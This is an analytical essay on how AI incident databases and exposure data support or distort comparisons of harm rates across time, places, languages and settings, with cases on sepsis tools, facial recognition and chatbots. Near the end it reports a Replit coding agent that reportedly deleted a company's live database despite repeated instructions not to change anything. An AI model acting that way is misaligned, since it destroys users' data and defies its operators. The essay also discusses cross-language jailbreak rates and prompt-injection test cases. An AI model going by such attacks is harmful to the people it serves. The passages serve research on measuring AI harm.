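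If the database catches 1% of harm in both years, the last factor is 1. Each year's count would be a hundred times too low, but a halving of the true rate would still appear as a halving. The same reasoning applies to the proxies for exposure. If the correct figure for suicidal conversations were 0.3% instead of 0.15% in both years, each year's exposure would double and the trend would be unchanged.

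This argument is sound, but it depends on a stable capture rate, and its own example gives some reason to doubt that incident databases have one. The AI Incident Database had two individual cases for 2024 and six for 2025, along with some safety tests and general articles. If bad responses rose by a factor of 1.7, two cases should have become three or four. With numbers this small, chance could easily explain the gap between that and six. But lawsuits and news coverage of teenage suicides may also have made journalists more likely to report such cases, much as one editor's curiosity added 15 entries about Kosovo.

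A change in which chatbots people use can also distort the corrected total. ChatGPT's share of chatbot users fell from around 80% to around 60% over the two years, so any error in applying its figures to other companies had a larger effect in 2025. And OpenAI says its later measurements may not be directly comparable with earlier ones.

One response is to model the reporting bias instead of assuming it is constant. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) describes a model that corrects for the delay between an event and its report, and uses Google search trends to separate real changes in risk from bursts of public attention. The model assumes that searches track how attention affects reporting. This seems more plausible than assuming that reporting is stable, though it is hardly certain.

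Even a stable bias cancels only when we compare two periods for the same group. Steady capture rates for both the hospital triage tool and the companion app wouldn't fix the earlier comparison between them.

### An index for insurers

Trout and colleagues attempt something broader, a ratio of incidents to usage for all frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. The incident side averages four series:

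- generative and frontier AI entries in the AI Incident Database
- OpenAI's disclosures, such as content moderation and reports of child abuse material
- Anthropic's disclosures, including banned accounts
- lawsuits involving generative or frontier AI

To measure usage, Trout and colleagues average Gemini's monthly users, ChatGPT's weekly users, daily ChatGPT messages, the volume of tokens (the units of text that models process) and what businesses spend on direct access to models. They count spending twice to balance the consumer figures. Before averaging, they divide each series by its 2023 value where they have one, so most series start at 1.

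By 2025 the incident index stood at 3.77 and the usage index at 19.26, so the ratio had fallen to about 20% of its 2023 level (3.77 ÷ 19.26). Leaving out every possible combination of one or two series gives 45 versions of the ratio, and it fell in 44 of them. The exception left out both the AI Incident Database and the lawsuits, leaving only company disclosures, whose data for 2023 are very incomplete.

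That is decent evidence that usage grew faster than recorded incidents. The size of the fall in incidents relative to usage is much less certain, because it depends on what counts as usage. Trout and colleagues found that the ratio of incidents in the AI Incident Database to business spending fell by 91% in two years, because spending grew 25-fold. They also found that the ratio of OpenAI's moderation actions to its messages fell by only about 12% from 2024 to 2025. The second comparison is better matched, but a company that gets better at detecting misuse will report more of it.

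Trout and colleagues acknowledge these weaknesses. They have only three annual data points. The incident index mixes harm that happened, harm that companies prevented and harm that plaintiffs allege. They also suspect that underreporting is growing as AI failures become too routine to make the news, which would make the ratio fall faster than the true rate.

The index also leaves out severity. The same report argues that the worst incidents are becoming more costly, and contrasts an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy with recent wrongful-death suits. If incidents per use fell by half while the average loss tripled, total loss per use would rise by 50%. Utilities avoid this problem by reporting the average number of outages per customer (SAIFI) separately from the average total time each customer is without power (SAIDI).

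### Teenagers and companion apps

A falling average is good news, but it doesn't show which users have become safer. Mengesha and colleagues concede that pooling platforms and ages may hide differences. Most of the high-profile suicides in which chatbots allegedly played a role involved teenagers. Character apps, which let users talk to invented personas, are popular with teenagers, and their designers made them agreeable and engaging. Character.AI, the largest, had 45 million monthly users in 2025, about a twentieth of ChatGPT's weekly total at the end of that year. The pooled rate might therefore hardly change even if Character.AI became much less safe.

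ChatGPT's data cover many teenagers. Scientific American reports that 59% of teenagers in a Pew survey used it, compared with 23% for Gemini and 20% for Meta AI. But teenagers may use it differently from adults, and averages for teenagers can also mislead. *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (Geo News, 2026) cites OpenAI figures showing that fewer than 2% interact with it for more than three hours at a stretch, which could still be nearly 20,000 in every million. Some of the people who died had confided in chatbots over thousands of messages, and a count of conversations gives such an exchange the same weight as a single worried question.

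Safeguards for teenagers can also fail while the average improves. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, from the nonprofit Common Sense Media, covers more than 4,000 prompts that testers tried before and after OpenAI launched a teen mode in August 2026. Some protections held up, others failed and some got worse. Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts, each linked to a parent's account, and no parent received an alert.

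OpenAI disputes this. It told Reuters that its alerts can take hours to activate after the accounts are linked, and that most of the tests may have ended before then. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 relayed the Reuters story in *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026). Common Sense Media replied that some accounts had been linked for long enough and that none produced a timely alert. Neither response gives a failure rate for ordinary teenage users, because the testers chose their prompts.

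Mengesha and colleagues suggest asking the same four-part question about under-18s on character apps, and their method allows it, but the numbers are hard to find. They found no figure comparable to OpenAI's 0.15% even for Gemini, the second-largest chatbot. Without one for character apps, the answer would probably be Unclassifiable.

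## The case for breaking the total down

A small companion app can hardly move a pooled chatbot rate, because an overall rate is the average of the rates in its strata, weighted by each one's share of exposure:

overall rate = (share of use in stratum 1 × its rate) + (share of use in stratum 2 × its rate) + …

The main argument for applying the lesson of outage statistics to AI is that the formula is the same whether the units are electricity customers or conversations. An overall incident rate can therefore hide a badly affected setting or group, just as the national SAIDI can hide South Carolina. The formula shows only that this is possible, and whether it happens depends on how uneven the harm is. The evidence on that is much better in hospitals than in police departments.

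### What an overall rate can hide

Suppose that 2% of an AI system's use takes place in a high-risk setting, with 20 incidents per million uses, and the other 98% has 0.5 per million. Then:

overall rate = 0.02 × 20 + 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.40 + 0.49 = 0.89 per million

The overall rate is close to the low-risk rate, so most users would find it a fair description of their own risk. But 2% of the use accounts for 0.40 of the 0.89, or 45% of all incidents. The high-risk rate is 20 ÷ 0.89, or about 22, times the overall rate, compared with a ratio of 5.1 for South Carolina. A company that knew this breakdown could prevent nearly half of its incidents by withdrawing the product from one small market. If it knew only the overall rate, it might spend the same effort on making every conversation slightly safer.

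Trends can mislead even more. In the next example, low-risk use grows ninefold in a year while high-risk use stays the same. Rates are per million uses.

| | Uses, year 1 | Rate | Incidents | Uses, year 2 | Rate | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk setting | 50 million | 1 | 50 | 450 million | 1.2 | 540 |
| High-risk setting | 50 million | 10 | 500 | 50 million | 12 | 600 |
| All use | 100 million | 5.5 | 550 | 500 million | 2.28 | 1,140 |

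Both settings became 20% more dangerous, yet the overall rate fell by 59%. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It happens here because high-risk use fell from half of all use to a tenth. Under Mengesha and colleagues' classification, the combined trend would count as Mitigating.

The usual remedy is to hold the mix of uses constant. With the first year's even split, the second year's rates give 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 12 = 6.6, which is 20% above the first year's 5.5, the same increase as in each setting. This calculation requires the exposure and incident count for each setting, so a total alone is not enough.

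This is a serious problem for the insurers' index, in which usage grew 19-fold in two years. If the new use was mostly routine office work, the ratio of incidents to usage could have fallen without any use becoming safer. Conversely, if people start using a system for riskier things, its overall incident rate can rise even as it gets safer in every setting, so breaking the total down will sometimes show that a product is safer than its overall rate suggests.

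### Hidden groups in medical images

Researchers who test AI systems encountered this problem well before anyone compared incident databases. In medical imaging it is called hidden stratification, meaning that a dataset contains distinct groups of cases that nobody has labelled. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a model for detecting collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. They scored it by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

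The model's overall AUC was 0.87. For patients with a chest drain it was 0.94, and for those without one it was 0.77. A chest drain is the usual treatment for a collapsed lung, so the model did better on patients doctors had already treated than on those whose lives might depend on the diagnosis. The overall score looked good because about 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test images had a drain.

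A second model, which detects hip fractures, found 98.1% of the 643 fractures in its test set, but 91.1% of the cervical fractures, which made up 13% of the total. Roughly seven of the twelve or so fractures it missed were cervical. Exposure is known exactly here, and the misses were clearly concentrated, with more than half of them in that 13% of cases.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three ways to find such groups. An expert can label the subgroups in advance, but only those the expert thinks of. An expert can also look through a model's errors for a pattern, which is how they noticed the drains. The third way is to have software sort the images into clusters and compare their error rates. On the chest X-rays, a simple clustering method produced a high-error cluster where 17% of the images had drains and a low-error cluster where 84% did. The same method separated the groups poorly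 on a set of bone and joint X-rays.

Researchers were still working on this problem in 2026. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) presents a method for identifying subgroups when the records that would define them are missing or incomplete. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that sorting results by recorded categories cannot reveal a failure caused by something nobody recorded, such as a subtle difference in how a hospital captures its images. Clustering may also miss these failures, because it relies on a model's internal representation of an image, and training pushes models to ignore this sort of variation.

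A breakdown of AI incidents has the same limit. Even if incidents look evenly spread across states, a group within each state may be badly affected.

### When a difference between groups misleads

Disaggregated evaluation means reporting a model's performance separately for different groups. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (2021) describes the many choices this involves and their trade-offs. Some of those choices affect the results, so the paper recommends that evaluators document what they chose and why. This is good advice for incident records too, because someone who divides a small total in enough ways will eventually find a breakdown that looks alarming.

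Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) warn in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that even the best possible model will usually perform differently across groups if the groups differ. For example, if a diagnostic model is right for 95% of clear-cut patients and 70% of borderline ones at every clinic, its overall accuracy will be lower at clinics with a larger share of borderline patients.

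| | Clear-cut patients | Borderline patients | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 80% | 20% | 90% |
| Clinic B | 40% | 60% | 80% |

The model looks worse at Clinic B, although it would treat the same patient identically at either clinic. Pfohl and colleagues suggest weighting the results so that the groups have similar cases, which is the same remedy as holding the mix of uses constant. They also show that if data collection differs between groups, both a simple breakdown and the standard statistical alternative may be invalid unless the analyst makes explicit assumptions about the bias this introduces.

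I would narrow the first warning, because it matters a great deal for deciding whether the model is at fault but much less for finding out who gets hurt.

 Clinic B's patients still get a wrong diagnosis twice as often as Clinic A's.

### One sepsis tool in four health systems

Hospitals provide some of the best evidence that a deployed AI system can perform unevenly, because they know how many patients it assessed. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, studied the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model. It estimates every 15 minutes how likely a patient is to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In August 2025, 731 US hospitals were using that version. The study covered 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays in four health systems.

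To compare the sites fairly, Wong and colleagues set the alert threshold at each site so that the tool caught 60% of sepsis cases. Specificity, the share of encounters without sepsis in which the tool's score stayed below the threshold, ranged from 83% to 96%. Multiplying a site's remaining share, between 4% and 17%, by its number of encounters without sepsis gives the approximate number of false alarms there.

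| Health system | Share of encounters | AUC | False alarms | Share of false alarms | False alarms per 100 encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14% | 0.82 | 5,300 | 32% | 16 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 16% | 0.85 | 4,100 | 24% | 11 |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 24% | 0.90 | 3,200 | 19% | 6 |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 46% | 0.92 | 4,100 | 25% | 4 |
| All four | 100% | | 16,600 | 100% | 7 |

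Michigan had a seventh of the encounters and almost a third of the false alarms. Its false alarm rate was more than twice the overall rate and about four times MetroHealth's. Because the number of encounters is known, we can say that false alarms were concentrated at Michigan, but not that injuries were. Wong and colleagues did not set out to measure the tool's effect on deaths or other outcomes.

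Much of the gap probably comes from differences between the two sites' patients. Michigan's site is a specialist centre with longer stays, and its median patient received 93 risk scores, compared with 11 at MetroHealth. More scores mean more chances for one to cross the threshold, and the two sites have about the same false-alarm rate per score. But the tool was worse at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it in Michigan, even when the researchers assessed each score separately.

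The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases also varied. It was 14 out of 100 in Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a hospital in Michigan that copied Emory's setting would have missed more cases. The tool gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so the study left out 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases but only 10% of Emory's.

A breakdown by type of patient revealed much less. Wong and colleagues also compared results by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found that performance varied mostly with how common sepsis was in each group. Someone who checked only these groups might have concluded that the tool worked about equally well for everyone.

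Earlier evidence also supports breaking the total down. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUCs in outside tests of the tool's first version ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The second version beat the first at all four sites, so the average improved, but the differences between hospitals remained. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults*, a review of many such tools, therefore gives more weight to the range of results a new hospital might expect than to a single pooled score.

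### Languages

Tests of language models also show uneven performance. Models tend to do worse in languages with little training text, which researchers call low-resource languages, though not in every one. Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, gave four models five tasks covering factual recall, science and the humanities. The models were far less accurate in low-resource languages than in English.

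*A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) finds fewer made-up statements in English and German than in Danish and especially Icelandic. Some of that difference may come from the measurement. The software that flags errors may raise more false alarms in smaller languages. The same sentence can also break into more tokens there, which gives the software more chances to flag something.

Models are not always safer in English than in low-resource languages. The usual measure of safety is the share of harmful requests that get past a model's safeguards. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) analyses 1.9 million responses from 61 model configurations in ten languages. Of these configurations, 22 were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages.

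The paper argues that the usual measure combines how robust a model is in general, how hard a particular request is to handle, how well the model processes the language, and any extra weakness for that request in that language. Its statistical model estimates each of these separately. The extra weaknesses tended to occur in lower-resource languages and in requests about physical harm, such as theft and weapons, so a breakdown by language alone would miss part of the pattern.

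*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) compares four models and finds that their answers got worse, by different amounts, in languages such as Hausa, Amharic and Twi. But one of them, AfriqueQwen, complied with harmful requests most noticeably in English, and Llama was relatively good at refusing them in Swahili. Grouping all low-resource languages together would hide these differences.

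The only measure of exposure in these tests is the number of prompts the researchers sent. They didn't measure how many people use each model in Icelandic or Twi, or what those people ask. Icelandic speakers might switch to English for difficult questions, for example. The results are good evidence that reliability per prompt varies by language, but they don't show that harm is concentrated among speakers of a particular language. They also aren't a cluster of reports, since nobody had to notice a failure and report it.

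### Wrongful arrests

Wrongful arrests after facial recognition searches are the opposite case, with well-documented harm and very little data on exposure. Police submit a photo of an unknown suspect, and the software returns similar faces from a database. *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, by Yu and Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), lists 14 people in the United States whom police wrongly arrested after a false match. The ACLU has represented several of the 14. Detroit police arrested three of them, and no other department appears more than once.

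That looks like a concentration, and the few available search counts make it look even stronger.

| Police department | Arrests on the ACLU list | Published number of searches |
|---|---|---|
| Detroit | 3 (2019, 2020, 2023) | 115 in 2020, 136 in 2021, 100 in 2023, 28 in 2024, 9 in 2025 |
| New York City | 1 (2025) | 9,850 requests in 2019 |
| Miami | 0 | 2,500 over about four years |

Detroit's figures come from BridgeDetroit, a local news outlet, and from Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. New York's come from the city's police department, and Miami's from The Washington Post's *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024).

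In 2023, Detroit had one known wrongful arrest in 100 searches. At that rate, New York's 9,850 requests would have led to almost 100 wrongful arrests in one year, but the ACLU list has only one for the city in total. Because Detroit's rate is based on one arrest, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 18. Even 1 in 4,000 would mean two or three wrongful arrests a year in New York.

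Detroit may really have been that much worse. But the share of wrongful arrests that get reported could also differ enormously between cities, because people can't report a false match they never hear about. In Miami, the Post found that police had told fewer than 7% of the people they arrested after using the software that it had been used. Since we don't know how many wrongful arrests went unnoticed in each city, it is safest to describe Detroit's three cases as a cluster of reports.

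The list of 14 is also incomplete. It omits Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested in 2024 (ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026). McConvey's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (2026) reports more than one such arrest in Jacksonville, Florida, so Detroit may not be the only cluster.

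Other counts differ. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented cases as of March 2026. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* calls Robert Dillon the fifteenth, although he is already one of the ACLU's 14. The AI Incident Database covers many arrests across the country in a single entry, so counting its entries by city would give a different total again.

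An electricity meter has one address, but it isn't always obvious which place an AI incident belongs to. Kimberlee Williams was at a military base in Oklahoma when security staff found warrants from Maryland, a state Williams had never visited. The case also involves an unknown third party, someone on a national email list for police and private investigators, who had run the search.

There is better evidence that police practice varies. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) examined detailed records from 23 departments and found that 15 had arrested people based on a software match, with no independent evidence linking them to the crime. This doesn't give a rate of wrongful arrests, and departments that hand over detailed records may not be typical. But it suggests that the risk of a false match leading to an arrest depends partly on the department.

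The racial disparity in Detroit's known wrongful arrests depends on the measure of exposure. All three people arrested are Black, as were all but four of the people in the 115 photos that the department searched in 2020. Black people's share of the wrongful arrests is about what one would expect from their share of the searches, but it is higher than their share of the city's population because police searched for Black suspects so often. Three cases are far too few to test whether the software makes more mistakes with Black faces. Federal testing has found that many algorithms do, though the most accurate ones now show very small differences.

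Detroit has since tightened its rules under a 2024 settlement with Robert Williams, one of the three. Its police can no longer arrest someone on a match alone or put that person in a photo lineup without independent evidence. The ACLU lists no wrongful arrest in the city after February 2023. But Detroit made only 37 searches in 2024 and 2025 combined, which would have produced about 0.4 wrongful arrests at the 2023 rate. Fewer searches mean fewer chances for a mistake, but the lack of new cases is weak evidence that each search has become safer.

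The Detroit Police Department also publishes more than most departments. Its *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2025) for the last full week of December breaks down the year's nine searches by type of crime, source of the photo, and race and gender of the person in it. Only one search produced a lead. The report doesn't include arrests, and the department told BridgeDetroit it had no figures on how often searches led to them.

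An audit should have filled that gap. ACLU's *Final Order of Dismissal and Settlement Agreement* (2024) required Detroit to review every case in which a facial recognition lead preceded an arrest or a warrant, using a log of requests that began in February 2017. The review had to cover arrests and warrants up to August 2023, which includes all three known cases. The department confirmed to BridgeDetroit in 2026 that it had finished the audit, but couldn't immediately provide a summary of the findings.

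## The case that present records cannot support comparisons between places

Detroit's three known wrongful arrests may partly reflect how closely people watch its police. The same doubt applies to any breakdown of today's AI incident databases by place, which might mostly show where people report AI failures and could make a dangerous country look safer than a safe one.

### From an event to an entry

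Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an incident must pass to appear in a public database.

| Filter | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| Detection | The harm occurs and is noticeable |
| Attribution | Someone recognizes it as an AI failure |
| Recording | Someone makes a record, and the record survives |
| Disclosure | The record reaches a person who reports it |
| Capture | A database picks up the report |
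| Scope | The report fits the database's definition of an incident |

A shocking chatbot answer in the United States that goes viral and draws a public statement from the chatbot's maker will probably pass all six. Their example of a harm that probably won't pass is a credit-scoring model that penalizes people in certain postcodes of a non-English-speaking country. No applicant can afford to challenge it, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model.

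Attribution is often incomplete even for incidents that reach a database. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports that more than a third of the AI Incident Database's entries since 2023 involve an unknown developer. Daniel Atherton, the database's editor, told Booth that when a scam circulates on Facebook, news reports name Facebook's owner, Meta, but not the tool that produced the scam. AI's involvement can also go unnoticed. A victim who never learns that the voice on the phone was synthetic would report an ordinary fraud, if anything.

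Companies rarely disclose incidents themselves. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 incidents with the involved companies' filings to the US securities regulator and found that the companies had reported only 33 (1.7%). Those filings are meant for investors, so a low figure isn't surprising. But *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) looked for company responses in the news reports behind 962 entries in the AI Incident Database and found only five that were official and proactive. Disclosure therefore depends mostly on victims, lawyers, researchers and journalists. Countries surely differ in how many such people are able to speak up, and in how well the law protects them when they do.

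Whether an incident gets recorded depends on even fewer people. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, examined the AI Incident Database in May 2024, when it had 657 incidents. Six named submitters and an unknown number of anonymous ones had submitted about 70% of them. The eight news sites with the most reports in the database all publish in English. The Guardian had the most, at 143.

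The interests of a few contributors can easily look like a pattern of harm. Richards and colleagues counted seven incidents involving police use of ShotSpotter, a product that locates gunfire from sound recordings. They caution that this focus may reflect the interests of the database's editors, because a small team of them submitted many of the reports.

The last filter, scope, can also inflate a count. The OECD's monitor groups articles within a rolling four-day window, so articles published further apart may become separate incidents even if they describe the same event. A wrongful arrest that leads to a lawsuit and then a settlement could appear three times in a country where the press covers each stage, but only once in a country where it covers just the arrest.

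### A tenfold gap from small differences

Mengesha and colleagues write that the biases at these stages multiply. Suppose two countries use AI equally and each has 100,000 incidents in a year. Each percentage below is the share of incidents that pass a filter, out of those that reach it.

| Filter | Country A | Left in A | Country B | Left in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 60% | 60,000 | 40% | 40,000 |
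| Attribution | 50% | 30,000 | 40% | 16,000 |
| Recording | 80% | 24,000 | 60% | 9,600 |
| Disclosure | 50% | 12,000 | 30% | 2,880 |
| Capture | 20% | 2,400 | 10% | 288 |
| Scope | 90% | 2,160 | 75% | 216 |

Country A ends up with ten times as many entries, although its pass rate is never more than twice Country B's. If Country B had five times as much harm as Country A, it would still have only 1,080 entries, half of Country A's total.

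Fixing one filter would only partly close the gap. If the database hired editors who read Country B's newspapers, and this doubled its capture rate there to 20%, the gap would fall from tenfold to fivefold. The other five filters would remain, and a database has little influence over most of them.

Outage statistics have a much smaller version of this problem. If federal data covered every customer in one state and 90% in another, a comparison of their total outage time would be off by roughly a tenth. An error that size would hardly matter for South Carolina in 2024, where customers were without power for five times the national average. But a fivefold difference between two countries' recorded AI incidents could come entirely from the filters.

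### Robotaxi entries and collision reports

California offers a rare chance to compare news-based entries with a fuller record, because companies that test self-driving vehicles on its public roads must report every collision within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* compares these reports with the AI Incident Database's entries on autonomous vehicles. The paper's co-authors include Sean McGregor, who founded the database and so has an interest in its success.

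The comparison covers 85 months by the paper's count, but its dates, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74. The database had zero to four incidents a month, while the state received up to 22 collision reports. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.123, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell in perfect proportion and 0 that they had no linear relationship. Because news can lag behind events, the researchers also shifted the series by up to six months either way. The highest correlation, at a shift of two months, was only 0.199, and no shift produced a statistically significant correlation.

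They then sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "Rapid Expansion", according to the number of incidents and whether it was rising. They did this separately for the two series and compared the results. The phases agreed in 15.3% of months, against 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa expresses such agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect:

kappa = (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) ≈ 0.062

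The paper attributes the mismatch to what each record measures. News-based entries depend on how newsworthy an event seems, while companies must report a California collision whether or not it is newsworthy.

The clearest example is the company Cruise, which suspended its robotaxis in October 2023 after one of them struck and dragged a pedestrian. Its reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. But incidents involving autonomous vehicles rose in the database over the following six months, as media coverage spiked. The rise wasn't statistically significant, but the number of entries alone would not have shown that Cruise had stopped running its cars.

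The test is somewhat harsher than it looks, because the phases could not match in 46 of the 85 months. The database had no incidents in those months, which put them in a separate phase, "No Evidenced Occurrence", while California had collisions throughout. In the other 39 months, the phases matched about a third of the time, which is still poor but better than the headline figure and the roughly one-fifth expected by chance.

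Low numbers also weaken the correlation. Suppose that collisions averaged ten a month with a standard deviation of five, and that journalists picked one in 16 of them at random. The correlation would be only about 0.4, because chance would account for most of the variation in such a small sample. The two records also cover different incidents, since the database's series includes some outside California and others involving Tesla's driver assistance and the navigation app Waze. The mismatch is therefore weaker evidence of biased reporting than the kappa suggests, but it is good evidence that monthly entry counts are a poor measure of how many collisions happened.

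This test follows one state over time and doesn't compare places directly. Places can differ much more than months do, so news coverage might still show differences in exposure, such as that San Francisco has robotaxis and most small towns don't. To compare risk, the entries would have to track collisions across places with different newspapers and reporting rules, and they barely track them within California.

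### Entries without a location

Many collections of AI incidents can't be mapped because nobody recorded where the incidents happened. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) catalogue 487 events involving AI agents, which are systems that take actions through software tools. They didn't record the country of the incident, the language of the source or where the system was used. They searched in English and warn that "counts track who publishes."

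One independent security research site is the first source for 75 of the 336 records in which a generative AI agent took the action itself. Of those 336 records, 24% involve actual harm rather than a demonstrated weakness. Leaving out that site raises the share to 31%, and leaving out the ten largest sources raises it to 40%. Since one publisher can change the figure this much, a country with a few productive security researchers could easily look like a hotspot.

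Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, studied 1,331 reported incidents involving children. They took 1,143 of them from the OECD's monitor, which assigns countries to incidents, but they didn't code country or region in their own dataset. They therefore report no geographic distribution and say their figures shouldn't be read as global.

Agarwal and Nene found no country field in the AI Incident Database in 2024, but the AIAAIC Repository had one. The table shows the main countries among the repository's 905 entries in May 2024. The last column uses approximate national populations.

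| Country | Entries | Share of all entries | Entries per million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 424 | 46.9% | 1.25 |
| United Kingdom | 59 | 6.5% | 0.86 |
| China | 53 | 5.9% | 0.04 |
| India | 21 | 2.3% | 0.01 |
| Canada | 18 | 2.0% | 0.44 |

Per person, the United States had about 86 times as many entries as India. Some of that gap must come from Americans' heavier use of AI. But if American incidents were 2.1 times as likely as Indian ones to pass each of the six filters, the gap would be just as large (2.1⁶ is about 86) even with no difference in use or safety. The United Kingdom also had nearly twice as many entries per person as Canada, and AI is unlikely to have been twice as dangerous there.

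The location field can record where an incident originated, the area it mainly affected, or both, so an American company's product that harms people in Kenya might count towards either country. Another 26 entries are listed under "USA; Global" and 21 under "Global", and it isn't obvious how to divide those among countries.

Agarwal and Nene warn that the databases may reflect the biases of submitters and reviewers, including biases related to country. Atherton told Booth that all the world's reporting is "a fraction of the lived realities" of people harmed by AI.

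Combining such entries with good exposure data can produce a rate that seems more precise than it is. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the AI Incident Database recorded 39 incidents involving autonomous vehicles, and companies drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in California. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* divides the first figure by the second to get 1.67 incidents per million miles, compared with about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers. As the paper acknowledges, the incidents come from several jurisdictions but the miles come from only one. The incidents also include near misses and software faults that no human driver would report to the police.

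A country field would still be worth adding because it would let researchers find local cases and see which places have no entries. But it could not recover the incidents that never got through the filters.

### Bias over time and bias between places

The usual defence of these records, which Mengesha and colleagues make, is that a stable bias cancels out between two periods. Comparing two places requires a different assumption:

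entries from A ÷ entries from B = (exposure in A ÷ exposure in B) × (true rate in A ÷ true rate in B) × (capture rate in A ÷ capture rate in B)

The last term is 1 only if the database captures the same share of incidents in both places. Here the capture rate, the share of incidents that pass all six filters, is 2.16% in Country A and 0.216% in Country B. If both rates stayed constant, their ratio would stay at ten.

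Suppose that in the second year Country A halves its incidents while Country B's double.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| True incidents, year 1 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Entries, year 1 | 2,160 | 216 |
| True incidents, year 2 | 50,000 | 200,000 |
| Entries, year 2 | 1,080 | 432 |

Both trends are correct, but in the second year Country A appears to have 2.5 times as many incidents as Country B when it really has a quarter as many. An international fund that allocated money by these totals would choose the wrong country, even after two years of consistent data.

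Biased records can still be used to compare trends. Country B's entries grew fourfold relative to Country A's, and so did its incidents. But the comparison requires a stable capture rate in each country, and one editor's search for cases in Kosovo was enough to change the rate there.

Another possible remedy is to estimate the capture rate and correct for it. Epidemiologists sometimes do this by comparing two incomplete lists of cases. Suppose one database has 200 incidents from a country, another has 100, and 50 appear in both. The first database has half of the second's incidents. If the two databases found their incidents independently, the first probably has half of all the country's incidents, so the total is about 400.

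Estimating the total number of incidents from the overlap between two databases assumes that each collects incidents independently. AI databases don't, because they rely heavily on the same news. A widely reported case will appear in both and an unreported one in neither, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too low. Kumar and colleagues merged 602 candidate reports from 17 types of source into 487 records, but they conclude that the duplicates can't be used to estimate how many events nobody disclosed or found.

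A correction for one kind of harm also might not work for another. Allmendinger and colleagues also checked whether companies' filings mentioned the general type of risk behind each incident, even if not the incident itself. They did for 67% of incidents in which a system failed, made errors or came under attack, but for only 2% of those that harmed society more broadly, such as disinformation. If the chance of disclosure varies this much with the type of harm, a capture rate measured on robotaxi collisions would be a poor guide to the rate for chatbots or credit scoring. The same problem affects comparisons between deployment settings within one country.

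A very large gap between two countries might still be meaningful despite these problems. If we knew that their capture rates differed by at most a factor of ten, a 100-fold difference in recorded incidents per use would show which country actually had more incidents per use. Present records give neither a limit on the difference in capture rates nor the amount of use.

### What incident records can show

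One well-documented case is enough to prove that a kind of harm can happen. Even if the case isn't typical, it can also show how the harm happened, which matters for preventing it.

Jiao and colleagues describe three such cases. In Almendralejo, Spain, school students used a commercial app to turn ordinary photos of female classmates into fake nude images. The girls had never used the app, so age checks or warnings meant to protect its users could not have protected them. In the second case, a 14-year-old talked for months with a persona on Character.AI before dying by suicide. A safety system that judges each message separately could miss the danger of such a relationship, because no single message has to break a rule.

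In the third case, an AI weapons detector at a high school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. The software's mistake was ordinary, and the serious harm came from a procedure that sent armed officers without first having a person confirm the alert. A better detector would make such incidents rarer, but a confirmation step could prevent them even when the detector was wrong. None of these lessons depends on whether Spain or Maryland has more incidents than other places.

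Records can also expose gaps in safety tests. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for AI agents. Every case in InjecAgent involves an attacker who hides instructions in material that the agent reads. The registry has 92 failures that involved no attacker, and 87 of them caused real harm. In one, a coding agent on the platform Replit reportedly deleted a company's live database after being told repeatedly not to change anything. The 92 records don't show how common such failures are, but they are reason enough to test for them.

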